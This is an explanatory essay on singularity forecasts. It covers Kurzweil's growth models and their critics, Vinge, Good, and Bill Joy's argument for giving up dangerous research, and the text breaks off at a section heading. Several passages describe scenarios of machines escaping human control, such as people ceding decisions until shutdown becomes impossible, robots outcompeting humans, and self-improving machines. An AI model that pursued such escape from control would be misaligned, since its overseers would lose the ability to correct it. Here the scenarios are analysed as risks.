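# Forecasts of a technological singularity and their critics

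## What a technological singularity is and who disputes the forecast

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has written about it at length, expects it before the middle of this century. Some people accept much of his forecast but dread what it describes, while others think he has misread the history of technology.

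The word "singularity" first appears in connection with technological progress in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The remark is one sentence long and should not be treated as a worked-out forecast. Later writers, including Kurzweil, print it as von Neumann's own words, but the wording is Ulam's, and Ulam does not say which of the two men put it that way. He adds a little further on that von Neumann judged the events leading up to the Second World War with amazing accuracy, but then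 thought another calamity extremely likely almost immediately after it, which never came.

The metaphor draws on both mathematics and physics, and later writers have emphasized different sources. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows beyond any finite limit. Dividing 1 by 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gives 10, 100 and 1,000, and division by zero is undefined. In physics, a singularity is the centre of a black hole. It is surrounded by an event horizon, and light from inside that horizon cannot reach an observer outside. "Singularity" can therefore suggest either growth without limit or a point beyond which nobody can see.

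### Three senses of the word

*The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes the singularity as the nearly vertical part of a very long accelerating curve that began with the evolution of life and now continues through technology.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, describes the singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as the moment when technology produces minds greater than human ones, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

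The remaining sense is older than the other two and was originally described without the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

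People often conflate three ideas about the singularity, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, distinguished in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. He gives each a modest version and a strong one. In the modest versions, which support one another, change speeds up, smarter minds would make the future stranger than gadgets alone could, and smarter minds could make themselves smarter still. The strong versions contradict one another. In Yudkowsky's example, someone predicts what computers will be like in 2099 by extending today's curve for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. That person is claiming to foresee what a superhuman mind will do, which the strong Event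 Horizon view rules out, and assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take it over, which the strong Intelligence Explosion view denies. Yudkowsky counts himself in the Intelligence Explosion school, so he isn't neutral, but the contradiction doesn't depend on which school is right.

Each of the three could happen without the others.

Vinge doesn't count accelerating change as a singularity unless it produces a superhuman mind. If engineers kept making computers faster for another fifty years and no machine ever became a better engineer than they are, the result in his view would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thinks von Neumann meant something like this, "normal progress".

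Prediction can fail with no runaway. Yudkowsky's illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997: to know where it would move, a person would have to play as well as it did. Yet Deep Blue never designed a successor. (A spectator who could not guess a single move might still have bet on the machine to win, which is some reason to doubt that life after superhuman intelligence would be *absolutely* unpredictable, as the strong version has it. Kurzweil says that he finds it difficult, although not impossible, to look beyond the horizon.)

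An intelligence explosion doesn't require a smooth curve leading up to it. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each event sets off, on average, more than one further event. If each improvement in a machine's intelligence leads to an average of 0.9 more, the process dies out after about ten improvements, including the first. If each leads to 1.1 more, the rounds of improvement grow (1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 and so on) until they meet some physical limit. Decades of slow progress could come before the ratio passes one, so nobody could predict the date from a trend line.

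A century of falling computing costs bears directly on accelerating change, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a mind can redesign itself or what anyone could foresee afterwards. Kurzweil's sense of "singularity" is the broadest, since he expects superhuman machines and a cycle of self-improvement as late stages of a single long acceleration. Most of his critics respond to this sense.

### Kinds of growth

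Much of the dispute is about the shape of the curve of technological progress. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Kurzweil argues that nearly everyone pictures the future this way and is therefore wrong about it.

A quantity in **exponential growth** is multiplied by the same factor in each period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. The growth can seem negligible for a long time. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings were enough, because they multiply the covered area by 128. An exponential curve has a finite value at every date, however steep it gets.

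**Double exponential growth** is faster because the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The first step is one doubling, the next is two, then four, then eight, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil claims that information technology grows this way, particularly its price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. He reasons that cheaper computing attracts more investment.

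**Hyperbolic growth** reaches infinity, on paper, at a definite date. An example is a quantity equal to 60 divided by the number of periods left. With six periods left it is 10, and it then rises to 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60, after which the formula would divide by zero. The first doubling takes three periods, the next takes one and a half, and the next three quarters. There are infinitely many doublings, but together they take only six periods. Doubling times also shrink in double exponential growth, but more slowly, roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Their sum grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite.

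A singularity in the mathematical sense requires hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil does not claim. He grants that his curves contain no rupture and that the growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". The growth would look like a rupture only to people with unenhanced brains. No formula can therefore give his singularity an exact starting point, because someone has to judge when change has become too fast to follow.

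**S-shaped growth**, which many of his critics expect instead, starts out like exponential growth and then levels off at a limit. With a limit of 100, a typical series (the "logistic" curve) runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91, 95. Plain doubling starts 1, 2, 4, 8, so a forecaster who has only the early figures can hardly tell the two apart. Vinge himself sketched a future of this sort, in which engineers fail to automate the ever more complex work of designing chips, hardware stops improving, and nothing ever "wakes up". He thought people would probably see the period as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

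### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

The dangers in dispute come mostly from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which the computer scientist Bill Joy abbreviated as GNR in *Why the future doesn’t need us* (Joy, 2000). All three terms have broader meanings in this debate than in ordinary speech.

In this debate, "genetics" means genetic engineering, or deliberately changing the genes of organisms, from crops and bacteria to human beings. Joy's main worry is an engineered plague.

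Nanotechnology here means building things atom by atom, though today the word often means little more than fine particles and thin coatings. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost any product very cheaply. Kurzweil expects "nanobots", robots a few millionths of a metre across, to work inside the bloodstream and the brain.

Robotics includes artificial intelligence. It covers machines that think as well as people do, with or without mobile bodies, and the hope of transferring a human mind into a machine.

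Joy grouped the three because they share self-replication, the ability of an organism, device or program to make working copies of itself. A bomb goes off only once, but a device that copies itself every hour, as do its copies, has more than a million descendants in twenty hours, by the same arithmetic that filled the lake. Living things and computer viruses already replicate. Joy points out that a runaway program at worst takes down a network, whereas a runaway organism or assembler would do physical damage, so an accident or one malicious person could do as much harm as an army.

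### Who the parties are

The main texts belong to one long argument, and several of their authors had read one another.

Vinge gave his paper in March 1993 at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that if it could happen at all, competition would make it impossible to prevent, and he listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

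In September 1995 The Washington Post (1995) printed the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose bombs had killed three people and wounded many others over seventeen years. Kaczynski rejected all industrial technology because he believed it destroys human freedom. In one passage he imagines a world where machines do everything better than people.

Kurzweil reproduced that passage in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had picked up a partial preprint at a conference in the autumn of 1998, where he met Kurzweil. The passage troubled him even before he turned the page and learned who had written it. Joy calls the bombings murderous and criminally insane, and one of them gravely injured a friend of his, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to confront it. His essay,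 published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, called for relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up lines of research that are too dangerous to pursue.

Kurzweil set out his full case, with a reply to Joy, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In 2016 Kaczynski published a second book from prison, *Anti-Tech Revolution*, which bases its case on competition between organisations. Kurzweil returned to his forecasts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Other critics, such as the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the political theorist Langdon Winner, have quite different concerns and ask what technology does to human limits and to self-government.

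These people do not divide neatly into believers and doubters, and Joy is the clearest example. He had thought that Moore's law would run out around 2010, until advances in molecular electronics changed his mind. He came to think that by 2030 industry would probably be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". (Hans Moravec is a roboticist who expects robots to succeed humanity.) Joy and Kurzweil disagree about what exponential change means, but Kurzweil writes that, of all the speakers at a 2003 conference on the next fifty years, it was mainly the two of them who took account of it.

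Kaczynski's forecast overlaps less with Kurzweil's. In the manifesto he only supposes that computer scientists will succeed in building superior machines, and a few paragraphs later he considers the case where they fail. He adds that nobody could conjecture the results if such machines made all their own decisions, which is close to Vinge's point about prediction. He is more definite about the human body. He thinks genetic engineering will probably change people and other organisms so much that, within a few centuries, none of them will exist in their present form. Kurzweil expects a similar change sooner and looks forward to it.

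Other critics doubt the forecast itself, because they think the growth curves will level off or that Kurzweil drew them badly. Their objections concern whether technological change has been accelerating and will continue to. The parties also disagree about whether predictions of abundance or warnings of disaster have held up better so far, whether anyone can hold back even a very dangerous technology when giving it up may hand it to a rival, and whether technology has made human life better.

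## The argument that progress accelerates towards a singularity

Kurzweil's case starts with history, and artificial intelligence comes in only towards the end. He holds that technology has been speeding up for as long as there has been any, for reasons that still apply, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out the reasoning together with a mathematical model. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, goes through it again point by point. The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

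1. Technology is an evolutionary process. Inventors try out variations, the market keeps the ones that work, and written records preserve them much as DNA preserves the designs of living things.
2. Each stage supplies better tools for the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and put them together by hand, whereas their successors design computers on computers.
3. Success attracts resources. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, which raises the growth rate itself.
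4. Every paradigm, meaning one method of solving a technical problem, follows an S-curve. When it nears its limit, a new paradigm takes over and begins an S-curve of its own.
5. So technology as a whole keeps accelerating, even though each method in turn runs out.

Exponential growth normally ends when a resource becomes scarce. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil considers this example but argues that technology draws on two resources that do not run short in the same way: the stock of earlier inventions, which grows with use, and the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets keep producing. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but he estimates that civilization will not come near that limit in this century.

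### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a graph in *The Six Epochs* that plots milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against the time before the next one. About two billion years separate the first life from complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the Web. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall near a straight line. Kurzweil expected readers to suspect that he had chosen events to fit the line, so he also combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same slope with more scatter. Critics dispute what such a plot can prove.

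In Kurzweil's models, the rate of technical progress doubles every ten years. He concludes from this that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

The 20,000-year figure depends on counting each decade in full at the rate it reaches only at its end. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year and doubles every decade, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. The century then adds up to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress. *Escape velocity*, the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk Kurzweil gave in 2005, reports him predicting 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, and the same method gives 10,220 and 20,460. The method also reproduces his remark that a century of progress will take only 25 years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100.

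Counting this way treats each decade as if it ran throughout at the rate reached only at its end. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years, and a century of progress takes about 30 calendar years. This lowers the total by a little over a quarter, which hardly matters to a claim this large. Kurzweil's comparison between the centuries is unaffected, because the same shortcut inflates his figure for the whole twentieth century, about 20 years of progress, by the same proportion. The ratio stays at ten doublings, or about a thousand to one.

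A more serious difficulty is that it is unclear what the years measure. *How Much Progress?*, a post from Princeton University's technology-policy centre, CITP, points out that doubling every ten years means growing about 7 percent a year. The post expresses uncertainty about what Kurzweil meant by "progress", takes it to be something like human knowledge or well-being, and concludes that the claim must then be badly wrong.

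### Five ways of computing

Kurzweil measured progress in computers by plotting the computing speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century.

The machines belong to five paradigms. The earliest are electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 United States census. Next came relay machines, such as one British codebreakers used in the Second World War, and then vacuum-tube computers, such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. The fourth paradigm is transistor computers, which were used in the first space launches, and the fifth is computers with integrated circuits, including personal computers. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, so on Kurzweil's account the trend is several decades older than the law.

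He had expected a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which would mean steady exponential growth, but the points curved upwards. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil argues that a new paradigm appears when the old one is failing because the failure draws money into alternatives, one of which usually already works in a niche market. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors were already selling well in portable radios. Kurzweil expected the same to happen to flat chips, which he thought would stop improving no later than 2019. He favoured three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, as their successor.

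This explains well why people look for a successor, but it is a weaker reason to believe they will always find one, because the supply of workable methods depends on physics as well as money. For computing, Kurzweil can point to four paradigm changes in about a century.

### The model

His model of computing begins with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge:

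V = C1·W

He also assumes that computers help people to learn, so that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

dW/dt = C2·V

Putting V = C1·W into the equation for learning gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so the model so far yields an ordinary Moore's law with a constant doubling time.

The 49 machines improved faster than that, so Kurzweil adds spending. Let expenditure on computing grow as N = e^(gt), where g is its growth rate, and let the increase in knowledge depend on the power of each machine multiplied by the amount people spend on machines. With k standing for all the constants together,

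dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W

Dividing by W shows that knowledge now grows at the rate k·e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. Starting from a stock of knowledge W0, the solution is

W = W0·exp((k/g)(e^(gt) − 1))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. This is a double exponential. To see how much the extra term matters, suppose that knowledge starts out growing at 10 percent a year. If spending stays flat, knowledge multiplies by about 150 in fifty years. If spending grows at 5 percent a year, it multiplies by about 5 billion.

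In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil misstates the solution as V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) and calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression reduces to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Its growth rate rises linearly, whereas a double exponential's growth rate rises exponentially. After ten periods, an exponent of t² has reached 100, while an exponent of 2^t has reached 1,024. His equations do imply a double exponential, and he solves them correctly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The error doesn't affect his dates, which come from a curve fitted to data on the machines.

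Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He calls this conservative because independent innovations multiply one another. For example, a better circuit, a better processor layout and a better algorithm that each double the speed together make a machine eight times as fast. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) began with a similar multiplication but decided that it was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching a growing store of it may take more and more computation. Kurzweil's equations also have no term for problems becoming harder once engineers have solved the easy ones, and much of the later argument about the trend starts from this omission.

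### From the curve to the brain

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines is

log10(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 1900 the power of 3.4 is 1, so the result is 6 − 11 = −5, or one calculation every 100,000 seconds, which is a little less than one a day. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The doubling times below follow from the slope of the curve.

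| Year | log10 of calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 0.1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 26.2 | 8 months |

To turn these numbers into a forecast about intelligence, Kurzweil estimates how much a brain computes. He assumes 100 billion neurons, an average of 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For the whole human race, he assumes 10 billion brains, or 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one brain around 2023 and that of all human brains around 2049.

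Kurzweil's dates depend little on his estimate of the brain's computing power, because the growth curve he projects is so steep. In the 2005 appendix he uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second, half the earlier figure, and the years do not change. He adds that simulating every detail of every neuron and connection might take 10¹⁹, about a thousand times as much. In 2001 he calculated that an error of a thousandfold would delay the milestone by about 9 years, and an error of a millionfold by about 17.

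For the years from 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counts only the simple calculations that artificial neural networks need, which he assumes are at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary computing. Without this assumption, the early dates would be about six years later.

Kurzweil's forecast for the 2040s depends much more on the steepening of the curve than his forecast for the 2020s does. If price-performance had kept doubling about every 14 months, the pace the curve shows for 2000, a thousand dollars would buy the capacity of one brain about four years later than he predicts, and the capacity of the whole human race about 18 years later, in the late 2060s. A reader can therefore doubt the double exponential and still accept something close to his forecast for the 2020s, but the forecast for the 2040s requires growth to keep speeding up.

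### Software and the year 2029

Kurzweil says that hardware with as much raw capacity as a brain is necessary but not sufficient for a computer to be intelligent. His main proposal for the software is to copy the design of the human brain by scanning it in ever finer detail and working out what each region does.

Kurzweil argues that reproducing the brain is more feasible than it sounds. A full description of one adult brain, including its connections and their chemistry, would take thousands of trillions of bytes. The genome that guides the brain's growth holds only about a billion bytes, which he estimates would shrink to about 100 million after allowing for repetition, roughly the size of Microsoft Word in 2001. The rest of the brain's information comes from repeated patterns and from experience. Engineers would therefore need to understand the repeating designs but could leave most individual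 connections to learning.

Kurzweil's best example of a brain simulation is a model of human hearing by the researcher Lloyd Watts, which follows five parallel pathways from the ear into the brain. It runs as ordinary software and can locate and identify sounds in many of the ways people do. According to Kurzweil, simulations like this need about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons they replace could in theory perform. By 2005 he counted useful models of a couple of dozen brain regions out of several hundred. He expected the rest within two decades, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. He also thought that by about 2030 nanobots could travel through the brain's capillaries and record it from inside.

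In 2001 he also considered a route other than copying the brain. He expected engineers to train large neural networks on language until computers could read and understand documents by themselves, which he thought would happen in the 2010s. The computers would then go on to read all the world's literature.

Kurzweil uses these trends to make the first of his two famous predictions, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil expected personal computers to have enough capacity by about 2020, and researchers to have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

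The software part of this argument is looser than the hardware part. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, notes that Kurzweil shows only that understanding of the brain is growing quickly in some sense. He doesn't measure how many more years of such growth are needed, or compare its pace with that of hardware. Scans that double in resolution each year produce twice as much data, but it is a further assumption that they produce twice as much insight.

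Kurzweil thinks that once a machine reaches the human level, it will necessarily far surpass it, because machines can copy skills from one another, while each person who learns French has to study just as long as the last. Kurzweil's company spent years training a computer to recognise continuous speech, after which any customer could download the result in seconds.

### How he arrives at 2045

Kurzweil dates the singularity by comparing the computing power of all computers with that of all human brains. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, he expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing by then. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as all living human brains.

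Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045. By the same reasoning, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He rejects the earlier date because he thinks the change to human intelligence would not yet be profound enough.

AI Impacts ask why the threshold should be a billion, when doubling all the intelligence on Earth within a single year might already be very disruptive. They suggest that a billion makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. They also note that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with the total stock of brains, although this matters less if computers last only a few years. The numbers also differ slightly from his own curve, which reaches 10²⁶ for $1,000 in about 2049. Most of these problems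 are harmless if 2045 is read as a judgment about when the change will have become overwhelming, and not as a date derived from the data.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's routes

Kurzweil argues that faster computers and a better understanding of the brain would bring machines to human-level intelligence. He draws on the older idea of an intelligence explosion to describe what would happen next.

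Good reached this conclusion with hardly any data, by reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil quotes the passage at length in *The Six Epochs* but stops just before this condition. Like Kurzweil, Good looked to the brain. He thought designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. A large part of his paper is a theory of how groups of neurons hold meanings and memories.

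Unlike Kurzweil's argument, Good's doesn't depend on a trend line. But his definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that the improvements will continue, because a machine twice as good at design as its predecessor might face a design problem three times as hard.

Vinge widened the argument by listing several ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might wake up together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they could reasonably count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. The list makes the forecast harder to refute, since the other routes would remain possible if artificial intelligence failed. But Vinge says that every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer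 hardware, so most of them would be blocked if hardware stopped improving. He bases his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades.

Kurzweil envisions both thinking machines and close links between people and computers. One objection to his law is that people could never think fast enough to keep progress accelerating. He agrees that unenhanced people could not, but answers that machines could improve themselves. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. One year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use some of it to make themselves faster still. At a million times human speed, they would make about a century of progress in an hour.

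### Why the growth stays finite

It is tempting to conclude that such a process must run off to infinity. Whether it does so, in the mathematics, depends on a small detail of how knowledge produces more knowledge. Suppose that

dW/dt = k·W^(1+p)

If p is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If p is greater than zero, however slightly, each increase in knowledge raises the growth rate as well as the amount. The growth is then hyperbolic and reaches infinity at the time

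t = 1/(p·k·W0^p)

If the starting stock is 1 and k is 0.1 a year, the stock becomes infinite after 10 years when p is 1, after 100 years when p is 0.1, and after 1,000 years when p is 0.01. It stays finite forever only if p is exactly zero.

Moravec was surprised at how little it takes for growth to reach infinity in a finite time. In one of his examples, the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power then grows as the square of knowledge, which is enough to produce the infinity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the border between growth that reaches infinity in a finite time and growth that does not. If the growth rate is x·(1 + log x), which is only slightly faster than proportional, the result is a double exponential, which stays finite at all times. If the logarithm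 is squared, growth again reaches infinity in a finite time.

Kurzweil works through the same possibilities in his appendix and expects finite growth, because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he thinks the record so far fits a double exponential. He also gives a reason for the logarithm. When a network such as the Internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises, but by less than double. He argues that this value rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so the value of the whole network grows as n·log(n). If knowledge benefits from being connected in the same way, it grows as a double exponential even without the growth in spending.

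He has a sensible reason, mostly from physics, for not predicting an infinite quantity. But the limit on matter and energy that rules out infinity also implies that his double exponential must eventually flatten. He accepts this, and expects the flattening to come long after the singularity.

### What people would gain

Kurzweil expects people to keep up with machines by becoming part machine. Billions of nanobots would enter the brain through its capillaries, communicate with neurons and with one another by radio, and so add new connections to the hundred trillion or so that a brain has now. Nobody would need surgery, and people could later direct the nanobots to leave. In 2001 he thought that this would eventually expand human memory a trillionfold. The nanobots could also replace the signals from the eyes, ears and skin with others, to produce a virtual reality as convincing as the real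 world.

The biological part of such a mind would hardly grow, while the artificial part would at least double in power every year, so before long nearly all of its thinking would take place outside the original neurons. Kurzweil still calls the result human because human beings have always tried to extend their reach and because the new intelligence would descend from human civilization.

He is more troubled by what would become of the individual. If a scanner copied his brain while he slept and the copy woke up in a computer, it would share his memories and insist that it was Ray Kurzweil, but he would still be lying in bed and would not agree to be destroyed. If surgeons instead replaced his neurons a few at a time, his friends would never notice a change, yet the result would be the same as copying him and destroying the original. He does not resolve this puzzle. He also holds that no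 objective test can settle whether a machine is conscious, and predicts that people will come to believe machines are conscious because they will be so convincing.

Ray Kurzweil expects people to live much longer even without moving into computers. According to his 2001 essay, life expectancy grew by a few days each year in the eighteenth century, by a couple of weeks each year in the nineteenth, and by almost half a year each year by the end of the twentieth. He thought that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year annually. After that, a person's expected remaining years would increase as they aged. Later, a mind stored as a file could outlast any particular body if somebody kept it backed up and in a format that current machines could read.

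The remaining benefit is material plenty. In *The Six Epochs* Kurzweil forecasts that devices in the 2020s will make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information, and that nanobots will clean up the pollution left by earlier industry. He therefore dismisses the worry that much longer lives would exhaust the planet, saying that it extends one trend into a world where nothing else has changed. His reply works only if the plenty arrives as early as the longer lives do. He also grants that the singularity will increase people's power to act on their destructive impulses, and he proposes separate ways to deal with that.

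In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both of his dates: human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and the merger with it by 2045. The size of the gain he predicts has varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045 through merging with machines, but in an interview when the 2024 book was published, he spoke of a millionfold. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, which would take a decade at one doubling a year.

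## Bill Joy's case for giving up dangerous research

People listened when Bill Joy proposed giving up some research largely because he had spent his career making computers more powerful. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote software that grew into the university's version of the Unix operating system, which spread so widely that he never finished his doctorate. He later co-founded Sun Microsystems, designed processors and helped create the Java programming language. In his essay for *Wired*, Joy says the Industrial Revolution immeasurably improved everyone's life and insists that he is not a Luddite, or enemy of machinery.

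Joy traces his alarm to the 1998 conference where he met Kurzweil. He was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from their panel. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear an inventor he respected argue strongly that they were close. Searle's objection would not have eased his alarm much, since a machine can take over somebody's work, or copy itself, without being conscious.

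Joy tried the idea out on friends. Danny Hillis, who had built a very powerful parallel supercomputer, told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy was not reassured, and the passage by Kaczynski in Kurzweil's book helps to explain why. Kaczynski describes much the same process as Hillis but does not find it comforting. In his account, people let machines make more and more decisions because their decisions are better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This happens without anyone seizing or surrendering power.

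Joy condemns the crimes of the man he quotes, but he reads the passage as a warning about unintended consequences, like the overuse of antibiotics that bred resistant bacteria. He thinks that calling its author a Luddite doesn't answer the argument. He also found similar reasoning in Moravec, who builds robots for a living, so the conclusion doesn't depend on hating technology. Toth-Fejel (2000), an engineer, objects in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* that Joy accepted a false premise along with the argument, that people are worth only the work they do. This objection seems unfair, because the passage predicts that a ruling elite might treat people without work as a burden, and someone can fear this without sharing the elite's opinion.

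### Weapons made of knowledge

Joy's argument depends on a comparison between the weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century and the technologies he expects in the twenty-first.

| | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics |
|---|---|---|
| What a builder needs | Rare materials and secret information for nuclear weapons; usually large programmes for the others | Mainly knowledge |
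| Who develops them | Mostly governments, for military use | Mostly companies, for profit |
| Who could do great harm | Mostly states | Small groups and individuals |
| What happens after release | A bomb explodes once | The product can copy itself |

Joy calls the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". It makes arms control much harder, because anyone can copy an idea without the uranium or refining plants that inspectors can look for. Control is also harder because companies expect to make fortunes from these technologies and nobody profits from publicising the dangers.

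Biological weapons don't fit this comparison well. A germ copies itself whether or not anyone has altered its genes, so the change in biology is that a few people might do what once took a state programme. How serious this is depends on how much practical skill an attacker needs beyond published knowledge, which Joy doesn't discuss.

### Plague, grey goo and robots

Joy's fear about genetic engineering is narrow. He approves of rice engineered to contain vitamin A, provided its developers take proper care, but he worries about a "White Plague". The name comes from a novel by Frank Herbert in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a contagious disease that kills selectively. Joy remarks that people are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. An army might also release such a disease deliberately, or a laboratory might release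 one by accident.

Joy follows Drexler on nanotechnology. Drexler had warned that artificial "plants" could crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days. Specialists call this the grey goo problem, and Joy thinks a simple laboratory accident could cause it. Someone could also attack with such devices without it being suicidal, because a designer could limit their effects to one region or to people with particular genes. Physicists had once persuaded Joy that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist told him that single-molecule circuits had become practical, and he came to expect the breakthrough to assemblers within twenty years.

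Robots could eliminate people without an accident or an attack. Joy quotes Moravec's comparison with South America, where most of the native marsupials died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. In a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of energy, matter and space until people could no longer afford to live. But Moravec thinks taxes on robot industries could support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. Joy also rejects Kurzweil's solution of merging with the machines. He thinks a mind moved into a robot would not be human in any sense people now understand, so humanity would be lost even if the procedure worked.

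Joy cites two estimates of the overall risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance" of making it through. Both are personal judgments, but Joy argues that even an optimist's figure allows for a very large risk.

### What the atomic scientists did

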